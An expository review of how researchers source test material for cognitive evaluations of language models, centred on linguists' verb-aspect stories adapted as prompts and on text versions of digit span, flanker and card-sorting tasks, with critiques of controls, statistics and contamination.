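# Human experiments, existing NLP datasets and new datasets as tests of cognition in language models

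## Three sources of test material for language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists test these models' memory, reasoning and language understanding to find out how far their abilities resemble human ones. Each test needs material, such as sentences, stories or puzzles, and a standard for judging the answers. Researchers get this material from three sources. They can use a *human-designed experiment*, which psychologists or linguists built for human participants and which comes with instructions, controls and usually human results. They can reuse an *existing NLP dataset*, which engineers originally made to train or rank software for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Or they can create a *new curated dataset* to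 answer a specific question about models, with items written by experts, paid crowd workers, a simple program or another language model.

### One question, three kinds of material

A researcher might test whether a language model understands that an unfinished action can still cause something. English verbs can show whether an action is finished or in progress, a property linguists call aspect. "Rob was washing the dishes" describes the washing as still in progress, so a loud noise shortly afterwards could well come from the sink, whereas "Rob washed the dishes" describes it as over.

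An existing human experiment fits this question almost exactly. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), de Langis, Park and colleagues took the dishes sentence from a set of 16 stories that linguists had written for studies with people, whose answers were already on record. Each story had two versions, one with the verb in the "washed" form and one in the "was washing" form. They asked seven models, among other things, what had caused the noise.

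An existing NLP dataset tests a question that is only close to the researcher's own. A common format is natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or remains open. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) mentions a dataset of this type on aspect, which Kober and colleagues introduced in 2020. Researchers can reuse its items and answers, but the format is much better suited to asking whether Rob finished washing the dishes than to asking what the washing led to.

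Ma and Miyao wrote new material instead. They chose 100 verbs with a natural endpoint, such as "build", and 100 without one, such as "run", and put each verb into two contexts, giving 400 premises, each paired with a hypothesis. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not entail that the carpenter built one, so the correct answer is "unknown". If a storm destroys the frame first, the correct answer is "false". "The athletes were running on the track" does entail that they ran, even if hail then stopped them. Ma and Miyao wrote the sentences with help from Google's model Gemini, and three native speakers checked them for grammar, fluency and adequacy. The correct answers come from semantic theory rather than from human judgements, which Ma and Miyao grant may differ from the theory. Their dataset contains no causes either. A new dataset for the original question would have to add a later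 event to each item and also collect human answers, since semantic theory does not settle what people will think caused a noise.

### Basic terms

One test question, sentence or story is an *item* (psychologists say "stimulus"). Ma and Miyao's results show why a test needs more than one kind of item. All seven models they tested scored 97% or higher on the bare running items, but six of them answered "true" at least 94% of the time on the bare building items, where the correct answer is "unknown". The running items alone would have made the models look competent. The models were probably using the rule that whoever was doing something did it. Such a rule is a *shortcut*, a way to answer correctly without the ability that the item should test. The two kinds of verb act as a check on each other. A *control condition* is a version of the item that changes only the feature under study, so that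 the researcher can rule out other explanations.

Grammar research relies on the *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in only one respect, one acceptable and the other not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". In a *probability measurement*, the researcher checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, without having to ask it which is right. A *cloze test* gives a comparable measure for people. Readers fill in a missing word, and if 70 out of 100 complete "He stirred sugar into his ..." with "coffee", then "coffee" has a *cloze probability* of 0.7 in that sentence. People's recorded answers to the same items are called *human norms*. A *template* is a sentence frame with slots that a program fills from word lists. "The [worker] was building a [structure]" turns 20 workers and 20 structures into 400 items,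 although these differ from one another much less than 400 separately written sentences would.

### The claim about lost quality

De Langis and colleagues prefer material adapted from human studies. They write that some researchers reuse NLP datasets or write new ones when they could have adapted such material. In their view, this lets researchers tailor the material to language models but "sacrifices the high quality offered by datasets designed by social scientists". They add that it leaves researchers without existing human data for comparison, and that many do not collect any.

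They make the claim in their survey of earlier work and do not test it. They do not study one question in the same models with material from two sources, and they offer no measure of quality. They also treat reusing datasets and writing new items as a single approach, although only new items have the advantage they concede, which is that researchers can tailor them. A reused dataset contains items that somebody else wrote for another purpose.

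Other researchers rank the sources in nearly the opposite order. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models. They recommend new datasets over reused ones, because reuse gives authors little control over the task and the scoring and makes it more likely that the items were in the models' training data. They also count human exams as reused material. Their recommendation is also a judgement, based on expert annotation of how people build benchmarks rather than on a comparison of results by source. The dispute therefore has to be settled, as far as it can be, one consideration at a time.

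### What decides between the sources

The best argument for using human experiments is that they guard against confounds, unintended differences between items that could explain the answers. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) note in *CogBench* that psychologists have used and validated these experiments over decades. They combined seven experiments on learning and decision-making into a suite with ten measures of behaviour and ran it on 35 models, using a scale where 0 stands for random choice and 1 for the average person. Two of the experiments revealed differences in behaviour that a test recording only the score would have missed. In one, the participant sees a few payoffs from two options and then makes one or six further choices. Nearly all of the models discussed in detail earned more than people did, but most explored very little, whereas people use some of their choices to explore.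 In the other, which measures risk-taking with an imaginary balloon that may burst, two versions of the same model earned the same score, one by never taking a risk and the other by always taking it.

Test items written by experts can still contain confounds, however. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell's essay on a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes a 2007 study in which infants preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the infants preferred the hindering puppet. The original study's first author objected to the new scenes in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference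 for the helper. Psychology's contribution here was less the original items than the repeated attempts by other researchers to find another explanation for the result. Mitchell finds such scrutiny rare in AI testing, but researchers can also apply it to datasets made by engineers.

The evidence on human norms favours de Langis and colleagues, at least for reused datasets. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about supportive language they agreed only 45% of the time, less than coin-flipping would achieve. One item in that task, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations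 or discussing her art", is labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 on average, where 100 means definitely supportive. Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on subjective matters such as humour and morality, so the agreement rate is unlikely to hold for arithmetic. Their study also shows that researchers can collect missing norms by paying people to rate items on sliders.

People can agree on a test's answers even if the test lacks *construct validity*, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 existing benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly. BBQ-accuracy, a score from a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. It is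 often the only bias score that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues note that bias tests could also disagree because their creators understand bias differently, but that does not explain why BBQ-accuracy resembles a test of reasoning.

A weakness of many laboratory studies is that they have few items. This lowers their *statistical power*, the chance that a test of a given size detects a difference that exists. A model that gets 12 of 16 independent items right scores 75%, but its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 54% to 96%. With 300 right out of 400, the range shrinks to roughly 71% to 79%. De Langis and colleagues presented every prompt in 30 wordings, which protects against a fluke of phrasing but adds no new stories. Psychologists can manage with 16 stories partly because they test many readers, whose differences are part of what they study. Repeated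 runs of one model are not a sample of that kind. However, having many items does not guarantee careful analysis. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, is worst for famous material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. When the key word of an item was blanked out, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When asked to answer so as to reach a given score, the models missed by 0.45 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. Some of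 this success comes from understanding rather than memory, since a model that understands the sentence "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can work out that it concerns extraversion. When the models had to reproduce an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, their text was on average no closer to the original than a general description of the trait, though GPT-5 came clearly closer. Even without memorization, personality tests are hardly more reliable, because a model that can tell what an item measures can produce whatever profile the prompt suggests. Contamination is less of a problem for experiments in which a program generates new items, and Coda-Forno and colleagues count this among the advantages of their suite.

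Test material must also suit a test-taker that only handles text. Researchers cannot simply carry over methods that rely on people's response times or on their forgetting. Voudouris and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests for human minds may be badly designed for non-human subjects, and that researchers may then credit AI with too much or too little. Mitchell notes that even when an exam or IQ test is valid for people, its designers assumed a test-taker who could not draw on an enormous store of similar questions and answers. Ying and colleagues therefore advise benchmark authors to treat psychological tests, such as the false-belief stories used to test children's grasp of other minds, as inspiration. *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) similarly recommends tasks inspired by human assessments but designed specifically for language models. The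 clearest advantage of a new dataset is that researchers can design it this way.

Reusing existing material saves time and money. Expert-written stories take time to produce, and researchers have to pay people to check items or supply norms. Ma and Miyao paid their three checkers £9 an hour, a small sum for knowing that the sentences are sound. But free material can give misleading results. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it will not predict how well the model handles larger ones.

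### Ivanova's advice on items

*Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, by the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova (2024; first version 2023), turns many of these concerns into 14 practical rules on what to do or avoid. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* has published the 14 points (Georgia Tech, 2025).

Several of the rules concern the quality of items. Researchers should not rely on famous items, such as the Winograd sentence about a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase, or on small edits of them. If the experimenter replaces "trophy" with "prize", a model may still reach the answer through the association between the two words. Researchers should also not put too much trust in items from crowd workers, scripts or language models. Because a model can process thousands of items, it is tempting to produce that many, but Ivanova warns that a test may be meaningless if nobody has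 rigorously checked them. Items written by a language model may also resemble its training data or use wording to which it assigns an especially high probability, and either could make the test easier for it. The 2023 version recommended "extreme caution" with such items.

People should take the test too, with the same items and wording, even when the answers seem obvious. The model should get any instructions that people need, and if people manage without practice, a model said to match them should manage without worked examples. Ivanova also suggests a simple control, which is to leave out the question and check whether the model still picks the same answer.

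These rules apply equally to all three sources. Copying a well-known human experiment unchanged goes against them, and so does using a large generated dataset that nobody has read. Ma and Miyao followed them only in part, since people checked their sentences but did not answer their questions.

Ivanova's last rule is not to jump to conclusions, since results for one model may not hold for another. Ma and Miyao saw this within a single family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), treated every unfinished building project as finished, while the version with 32 billion answered 91% of those items correctly. Results about a model date quickly because developers soon replace it with a larger or better-trained one, but a flaw found in a test, such as a missing control or a label that most people reject, affects the results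 of every model later given the test.

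## Stories written by linguists to test the meaning of verb aspect

Linguists call the verb form in "Rob washed the dishes" perfective and the one in "Rob was washing the dishes" imperfective. Both are in the past tense. The imperfective leaves open whether the event was completed only for events with a natural endpoint, such as washing the dishes, and not for events like running.

Readers seem to use the verb form when they look for causes. They put a finished event aside, but keep an unfinished one in mind and can use it to explain something that happens several sentences later. Andreas Schramm, now at Hamline University, wrote a set of short stories based on this idea for a 1998 dissertation. Schramm and Michael Mensink, who ran the main human experiment with the stories, also co-wrote the study in which de Langis and colleagues gave them to language models.

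### Rob, the dishes and the loud noise

The story about the dishes opens with a couple, Rob and Alisha, who divide up the housework each day. Today Alisha has the living room and Rob has the kitchen. The next sentence is the only one that differs between the two versions, and is either "Rob was washing the dishes" or "Rob washed the dishes". Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a special vase. "Started arranging" leaves her job unfinished, so in both versions the vase is a second possible source of trouble.

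The next several sentences are filler about Alisha's terrible day. She overslept, missed her bus, got a reprimand from her boss, and forgot her purse, and her lunch date never showed up. These details are unrelated to the dishes or the vase and are there to push the kitchen out of the reader's immediate memory. The reader then reaches the sentence "Suddenly there was a loud noise" and the question of what caused it. A dropped plate is a good answer if Rob is still at the sink, but the vase is the better one if he has finished.

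The other 15 stories follow the same plan, and all use events with an endpoint. In one, Shelley passes a pickup on a narrow road, then a deer runs out and she feels a bump. In another, Mozart composes a sonata for a rich customer, goes out drinking, and comes home to find his wife crying because there is no money for food.

The verb form, however, is a stronger clue in some stories than in others. In one story, Miriam "was sending" or "sent" Carl a message agreeing to move in with him, and Carl is later depressed. If she sent it, her answer can hardly be the reason. In another, a surgeon "was applying" or "applied" a risky new procedure, and the patient gets worse. A completed procedure explains that just as well as one in progress. Stories written by experts can still be uneven in this way, and in a set of 16, each story with a weak clue has some effect on the overall result.

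### What people did with the stories

*Subtleties of Grammar-Cued Aspect* (Schramm, 2014) describes an experiment with 48 native English speakers and 25 advanced learners from Saudi Arabia. They read the stories and wrote down what had caused the surprise. They also completed words from a few letters, such as "DI" followed by four blanks in the dishes story. A reader who still has the dishes in mind should tend to write "DISHES". The puzzle appeared either right after the sentence about the dishes or after the noise. The early puzzle tests whether readers noticed the verb form at all, since stories rarely use the imperfective to advance the plot. The late one tests whether the event comes back to mind when there is something to explain.

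Schramm and Mensink published the results two years later in *Processing of Aspectual Meanings by Non-Native and Native English Speakers* (2016), concluding that the verb form affects which events native readers can draw on as causes. According to the figures reproduced in Riddle's *Aspect Comprehension And Processing In Narratives By Native Spanish Speakers* (2017), native speakers completed the early puzzle with the story's word 69% of the time after an unfinished event and 56% after a finished one. After the surprise, the rates were 61% and 42%, so the gap widened when readers needed a cause. The Arabic-speaking learners showed almost no gap after the surprise, at 46% and 42%.

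"People" here therefore means fluent native readers, and even they vary. Schramm (2015), in *Differential Processing of Aspectual Meanings by Higher and Lower-Skilled Readers*, unexpectedly found that it was the weaker readers who recalled a cause better during reading if it was in the imperfective. Riddle gave the stories to 18 Spanish speakers learning English. Their word completions followed the native pattern in direction, but they left almost all the questions about causes blank, probably because they could not write an answer in English or did not dare to. The same test can work for one population and fail for another, so a test that works for people may fail for language models.

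### Turning a paper booklet into prompts

De Langis and colleagues kept the original instructions as far as they could. They changed "circle your answer" to "respond with your answer", added headings and a fixed answer format, and showed the model one story at a time so that earlier stories could not influence later ones. Oddly, the prompt still included the human experiment's instruction to complete words "as quickly as possible" and with the first word that came to mind.

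A model's answer can change with the layout of a prompt, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of the general instructions, with different wording and sentence structure. They combined each version with ten layouts, which differed in spacing, capital letters, punctuation and the order of the parts. This gave 30 variants of every prompt.

They ran the prompts on a smaller and a larger model from each of three families with freely available weights: Google's Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). The seventh model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. To save memory, they ran the three larger open models in compressed form, which may have made them less accurate. The scores below are for models from 2024, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

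### Truth judgments

The first experiment tested whether models understand that an unfinished event has not reached its end state. After a story in which Lena "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, the model judged a short phrase, "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs", as "True", "False", "Both" or "Can't Decide". The table shows how often models and people gave the answer that semantic theory predicts.

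| Verb form in the story | Phrase | Predicted answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched or nearly matched people on finished events, but they mostly answered as if unfinished events had finished too. The averages in the study's appendix imply that models accepted "Lena downstairs" about 64% of the time after "was running". This assumes the averages are shares of "True" answers rather than of correct ones, since only then do they fit the table. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because its only worked example combines a finished event, a phrase describing the end state, and the answer "True", and the models already did well on that combination.

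The human answers are the most valuable part of the data the researchers inherited. People departed from the theory in 29% and 39% of their answers about unfinished events. If the answer key came from theory alone, those answers would count as errors, and models would have to do better than the people they are supposed to resemble. The theory also doesn't settle which answers are correct. Ma and Miyao treat an unfinished event as leaving the outcome unknown, and by that standard "Can't Decide" would be a reasonable answer about Lena. But models gave neither "True" nor "False" in only 9% of their responses, so a different key would not help them much.

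Independent evidence confirms that ordinary speakers disagree with the textbook here. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, asked people whether "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily means that "I ate a strawberry" is true. In an earlier study without context, opinions had split on most such phrases, possibly because people rarely stop eating a strawberry halfway. The researchers therefore added an interruption, such as a bird stealing the fruit, and collected about 50 answers for each phrase. For roughly half of the events that take time and have an endpoint, answers did not shift significantly towards "No". Some of these, such as writing a novel, had leaned towards "No" from the start. Answers for others stayed mixed, since somebody who was reading a book and stopped did, in one sense, read a book. GPT-4's answers roughly followed the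 broad classes of events but did not match the spread of human answers to particular phrases.

The human figures in the table come from data that Schramm and Mensink posted in 2024 under a title about learning aspectual meanings. De Langis and colleagues do not describe the participants, which is a weakness because learners and native speakers differ on these stories. Still, the gap between 18% and 71% is large enough that it probably does not depend on who the participants were.

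The models also received the critical sentence without its story. Some did better and others worse, but scores on unfinished events stayed low. This rules out the simplest explanation for the low scores, that a strange story confused models that otherwise understood the grammar.

### Completing words

The word puzzle transfers less well to language models. Riddle gave participants a booklet of about 60 pages, with each puzzle on its own page, and told them not to turn back, so they had to rely on memory for the late puzzle. A language model has the whole story in its input at every step, so it cannot forget the dishes as a reader can. Its output depends on how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this mechanism differs fundamentally from human working memory, and they advise caution.

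They report that models supplied the story's word less often after the surprise than right after the critical sentence, by 33% on average. The pooled rates in the appendix are 39% and 52%, which is a fall of 25% from the starting rate. The fall is 33% only if it is divided by the lower rate. Native readers also supplied the word less often after the surprise, falling from about 62% to 51% averaged over both verb forms. The models' decline was therefore steeper than the readers', but not drastic.

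The effect of verb form is less clear. In the main text, the researchers describe the models as roughly human-like at the early position, with the difference between verb forms shrinking later. But their appendix gives 41% for unfinished events and 49% for finished ones, the reverse of the human pattern. Either the labels are switched or the pooled analysis contradicts the description of the figure. Until this is resolved, the experiment supports only the conclusion that the models' completions depended on how recently the word had appeared. It provides little evidence about whether they kept track of an unfinished event.

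### Naming the cause

The stories were designed for the third experiment, which does not depend on a theory of memory. The model reads the whole story and explains the noise in its own words. Averaged over models, 35% of the explanations named the event from the critical sentence when it was unfinished and 17% when it was finished. So the verb form influenced the models' explanations in the same direction as people's. Most models named the unfinished event less often than people did, but the larger ones came closer. Model size made no such clear difference in the other two experiments.

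About a third of people also blamed an event that was already over, twice the models' rate. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that people read more flexibly and try harder to make a story coherent. The stories allow this reading, since a stack of plates can still fall over once the plates are clean.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, however. An OpenAI model scored the answers, with instructions to accept those that referred to the event as unfinished and reject those indicating that it had been completed. Under that rule, "a plate that Rob had washed slipped off the rack" could be scored as if it didn't mention the dishes at all. One author scored 128 answers by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the automatic scores (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that the scorer applied the rule consistently,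 but not that the rule was right for finished events.

Models did the word puzzle and the causal question in the same prompt, and they named the critical event more often when the puzzle came late. The researchers had no hypothesis about this. A plausible explanation is that a model that has just written "DISHES" is more likely to mention dishes in its next answer. The rates printed for this comparison do not fit the other averages, so only the direction of the difference is worth taking seriously.

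No model resembled people across all three experiments. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters explained the surprises much as people did, but its truth judgments were far from human. The researchers therefore doubt that any of the models handles aspect the way people do. The causal question alone would have given a better impression of the large models.

### Thirty wordings of sixteen stories

The truth judgments require 1,920 prompts per model (16 stories × 2 verb forms × 2 phrases × 30 wordings), or 13,440 for all seven models. With this many prompts, almost any difference is statistically significant. The appendix reports an F value, a ratio of explained to unexplained variation, of 10,363 for the difference between "Lena downstairs" and "Lena not downstairs". Values above about 7 would pass the study's threshold.

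The threshold only has meaning relative to what the researchers want to generalise to. The 30 wordings support a claim about other wordings of the same task. A claim about how models understand aspect also has to hold for other stories, and for that the sample size is 16. Two separate sources of error are involved, and more wordings reduce just one of them:

error² = (variation between stories)² / 16 + (variation between wordings)² / (16 × number of wordings)

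Suppose a test has 16 stories, the effect of the verb form varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and measuring it in one story with a single wording adds an error of 50 points. With one wording per story, the average effect is uncertain by about 13 points. Thirty wordings per story reduce this to about 5.5, which is the best argument for the method. Three hundred would reduce it only to about 5.05, and no number of wordings can reduce it below 5, which is 20 divided by the square root of 16. Doubling the number of stories would lower this limit to about 3.5.

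The analysis in the appendix only partly allows for this. It gives each story its own baseline, so some stories can be easier than others, but it assumes that changing the verb has the same effect in all of them. The stories about the surgeon and the unsent message suggest that the effect varies. A more cautious analysis would let it vary by story and report wider margins of error. The large gap in the truth judgments would remain, but smaller differences, such as those between model families, could easily change.

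Results also varied by type of event in Ma and Miyao's larger dataset. When a sentence stated that something had interrupted an event, the seven models correctly rejected the claim that it was completed 46% of the time for movement towards a goal, such as crossing, but only 18% of the time for making something, such as building. The dataset has only eight verbs of the first kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Schramm's stories include a pickup to overtake, a sonata, a business proposal and a meal, but have too few events of each kind to reveal such a difference.

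### Later tests of aspect

De Langis and colleagues noticed that models which failed the truth judgments could still recite the definition of aspect. They speculated that models have learned the rule but don't apply it, unlike most human speakers, who apply it without being able to state it. Ma and Miyao tested a similar idea by putting the rule in the prompt. On bare sentences such as "The carpenter was building a gazebo", Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 2% to 36% correct, while a Mistral model rose from 2% to 6%. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from 47% to 89% on these sentences but dropped from 97% to 72% on the running sentences, where the event did take place.

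Asking the models to reason step by step made this trade-off worse. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters went from 6% to 98% on the building sentences and from 100% to 15% on the running ones. It had switched from treating events in progress as completed to treating them as not having happened at all. A test with only unfinished building projects would have shown a large improvement. Schramm's stories have no events like running because the linguists deliberately held the type of event constant. That was sensible for human readers, who were not expected to deny that a man who was dancing had danced, but it leaves out a control condition that turned out to be necessary for language models.

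*CoRE* (2025) examines unfinished outcomes with and without the surrounding story, much as the Lena experiment did. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tests Chinese and Japanese, whose markers for a completed prior event do not change with tense and are mostly used for other purposes. *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (2026) draws on Ma and Miyao but uses its own test designs. These extend to Mandarin and separately vary whether something interrupted the event and whether the grammar marks the event as complete. These papers test what follows from a sentence, and they do not replace the question about the noise.

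Repeating that question with current models would be easy because the stories and procedure already exist, but the stories may be in the models' training data. Riddle's thesis, online since 2017, prints all 16 in full, with both verb forms side by side and an explanation of what each sentence is for. De Langis and colleagues report no check for contamination. Models scored low in 2024, so memorised answers probably didn't help much then, but a high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret. Researchers would first have to write new stories to the same plan, which would also help with the problem of having only 16.

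## Laboratory tasks given to models: card sorting, flanker, digit span and sentence agreement

Schramm's stories are printed text, so a model can do them much as people do, except for the word puzzles. Many classic laboratory tasks are hard because the experimenter shows something briefly and then removes it, asks for a fast answer, or changes the rules without saying so. A prompt can copy the wording of such a task but often not these conditions.

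De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) turned five such experiments into prompts in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. Their revised version, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), reports more tasks and partly different results. Both versions focus on the six open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models from the study of verb aspect, again with 30 wordings of each prompt.

### Digit span

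In the digit span task, an examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. Adults manage about seven digits, and psychologists take this as a measure of how much someone can hold in mind for a few seconds. The average drops to about five when people have to repeat the list in reverse. The reversed version counts as a test of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and work with it, because people have to rearrange the digits as well as store them.

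The text version of the digit span task gives the model two worked examples and then a random list of 7 to 50 digits. All six models repeated lists of 50 almost without error, so the researchers never found a limit. Repeating the digits in reverse was harder. With 15 digits, the larger Llama model got 83% of the lists right, the smaller one 18%, and the smaller Qwen model none.

The forward result is poor evidence about memory because, as with the story about the dishes, the model still has the whole text in its input when it answers. It is copying the digits, and a person reading them off a sheet of paper would have no meaningful limit either. Models also have the list in their input when they reverse it, but reversal probably gives them more trouble because their training text contains many repeated passages and very few reversed ones.

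The two versions of the paper draw opposite conclusions from the backward task because they compare the models' scores with different baselines, and both comparisons are correct. In 2025 de Langis and colleagues compared the models' backward and forward spans and called the models' working memory "notably weaker". In 2026 they compared the backward span with the human average of five and concluded that models have larger working memory than people.

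The 2026 version adds tasks that keep people busy between the things they have to remember. In the reading span task, for example, the participant judges whether a sentence makes sense, then sees a word to memorise, and recalls all the words after several rounds. The judging stops people from silently repeating the words, and they get roughly 48% right. The models got 66% to 98%. A model still has all the words in its input, with the sentences as extra text between them.

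People did better than the models in only one kind of memory task, the n-back. Participants see one letter per turn and say whether it matches the letter a given number of turns earlier. When the distance is two turns, people score about 91%, while the six models scored between 68% and 89%. Forgetting cannot explain the models' errors, since all the letters remain in the conversation. The model has to pick out the right earlier letter, and which letter that is changes every turn.

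### The flanker task

Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced the flanker task in 1974. Participants see a row of letters and respond only to the middle one, pressing one key for X or C and another for B or V. Every letter in XXCXX goes with the same key, but in BBCBB the outer letters, called flankers, go with the wrong one. Responses typically take 300 to 500 milliseconds. People answer 93% to 96% of the conflicting rows correctly, but they take longer. Psychologists measure this delay because it shows the extra time needed to suppress the response associated with the flankers.

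Models have no reaction time comparable to a person's, so de Langis and colleagues scored accuracy instead. They wrote 32 rows of 5 to 11 letters and asked the models to answer with "A" or "L". The models were nearly perfect on matching rows and got 40% to 60% of the conflicting rows right. Even when they answered a conflicting row correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability than on matching rows.

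With two possible answers, guessing would produce about 40% to 60% accuracy. A model that always followed the flankers would score close to zero on conflicting rows, so the models don't seem to be simply failing to ignore them. The 2025 version raises the possibility that the models could not reliably tell which letter was in the middle, but doesn't settle it. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and if one token covered several letters, the model would not receive those letters separately. For the 2026 version, de Langis and colleagues checked that no two letters in their rows shared a token, which rules out this explanation.

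A model may still have trouble finding the sixth letter of eleven, which takes something like counting. People don't have this problem because the target appears where they are already looking. The matching rows can't reveal the difficulty because any letter in them leads to the right answer. A better control would require finding the middle letter without any conflict, such as asking the model to name the middle letter of HKCRT.

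In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Leading models failed as the list of words grew longer, and the researchers conclude that the models' attention mechanism lacks executive control, the ability to direct attention and override automatic responses. But a longer list also makes it harder to keep one's place, and the conflict in each word does not increase with the length of the list, so the failures may come from losing track of position instead.

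### Card sorting

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task dates from 1948. Each card shows some coloured shapes, such as two red triangles, and the participant matches it to one of four other cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether the match was right. Later, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the participant has to notice the change and find the new rule. The task measures cognitive flexibility, the ability to give up a rule that has stopped working. People who lack it keep sorting by the old rule, an error psychologists call perseveration.

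In the text version of the card sorting task, the model reads "two red triangles" and chooses among "one red circle", "two blue crosses", "three yellow stars" and "four green triangles". It sorts 102 cards in one long conversation. In the 2025 version, the models got 27% to 44% right, against 70% to 80% for people. In the 2026 version, the same six models got 12% to 32% right with a prompt based on the human instructions, against 77% for healthy adults. Their scores rose to between 28% and 50% when the prompt also explained a strategy.

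A player who picked one of the three rules at random for every card would be right a third of the time, so most of the models were at or below guessing level before they received the strategy. The strategy is just to keep the same rule after a correct answer and switch to a different one after a wrong answer. Each change of rule then causes one unavoidable error and, on average, one more before the player finds the new rule. Over 102 cards and five changes, a player who remembers only the last turn would make about 11 errors and get 89% correct. The models had the instructions and the feedback in front of them and still fell far short of this. This is better evidence of a real weakness than the flanker result, since neither forgetting nor a failure to discover the method can explain it.

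It is unclear what kind of weakness this is, because the errors changed between versions. In the 2025 version, 31% to 50% of the answers followed the previous rule, which looks like perseveration. In the 2026 version the rate was 10% or less, which de Langis and colleagues explain by saying that the models never learned a rule well enough to keep following it. But random choice among three rules would match the old one about a third of the time, so the low rate may partly reflect a stricter way of counting these errors.

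The prompts may also have misled the models. The appendix of the 2026 version prints three wordings of a prompt, each with the same incorrect example of sorting by count. The example matches "two yellow triangles" with "four green triangles", which have the same shape, but the correct match by count is "two blue crosses". Another example, for colour, pairs "two red circles" with "one red circle", which also match by shape. The researchers print these prompts to show how they varied the wording, and other prompts in the appendix have correct examples, so the mistake may have affected only some of the runs. It arose when the test was adapted for models. The human version could not contain it, because its instructions deliberately leave out the possible rules.

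### Whether models should reason before answering

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In 2025 de Langis and colleagues left out these reasoning models and did not ask the others to work step by step. They argued mainly that the human tasks prevent deliberate thinking by demanding fast reactions and showing the material only briefly, so the models shouldn't get to deliberate either. They also needed to read probabilities at specific points in a response, which is difficult with some commercial models.

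The parity argument is strongest for the flanker task, because someone with a minute to study each row would make almost no mistakes and the effect psychologists want to measure would disappear. But the argument also undermines the comparison of accuracy. Conflicting flankers slow people's responses by milliseconds, while in models their effect can only appear as errors, so 95% accuracy for people and 50% for models do not measure the same effect.

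The argument is weak for card sorting. Even if participants have to answer quickly, they still need to guess the rule, compare their guess with the feedback and drop it when it fails. Digit span also allows deliberate effort, since people usually rehearse the digits silently. A ban on written reasoning limits a model to the computation it can do while producing the answer. That is different from time pressure, and nobody knows how much human thinking it corresponds to.

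The 2026 version adds reasoning models, which did much better on conflicting flanker rows. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 47% of these rows right, and a version of it trained to reason got 91%. With reasoning, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 64% to 98.5%. The reasoning models wrote hundreds of tokens or more, and about as many for matching rows as for conflicting ones. They reached human accuracy but did not share the human pattern of taking longer when the letters conflict.

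Reasoning did not fix the models' poor card sorting. The reasoning version of the small Llama model scored between 14% and 30%, depending on the prompt, and the ordinary version scored between 28% and 33%. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, reached 53% with the best prompt, compared with 39% for Qwen2, but Qwen3 is a newer generation, so reasoning may not explain the difference. When reasoning, the models often exceeded a limit of 30,000 tokens, made up cards, or did not follow the strategy in the prompt.

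Leaving out reasoning is therefore defensible when a study tests what a model can do in a single step, but not when it compares the model's abilities with people's, because on the flanker task leaving it out accounts by itself for most of the gap between models and people.

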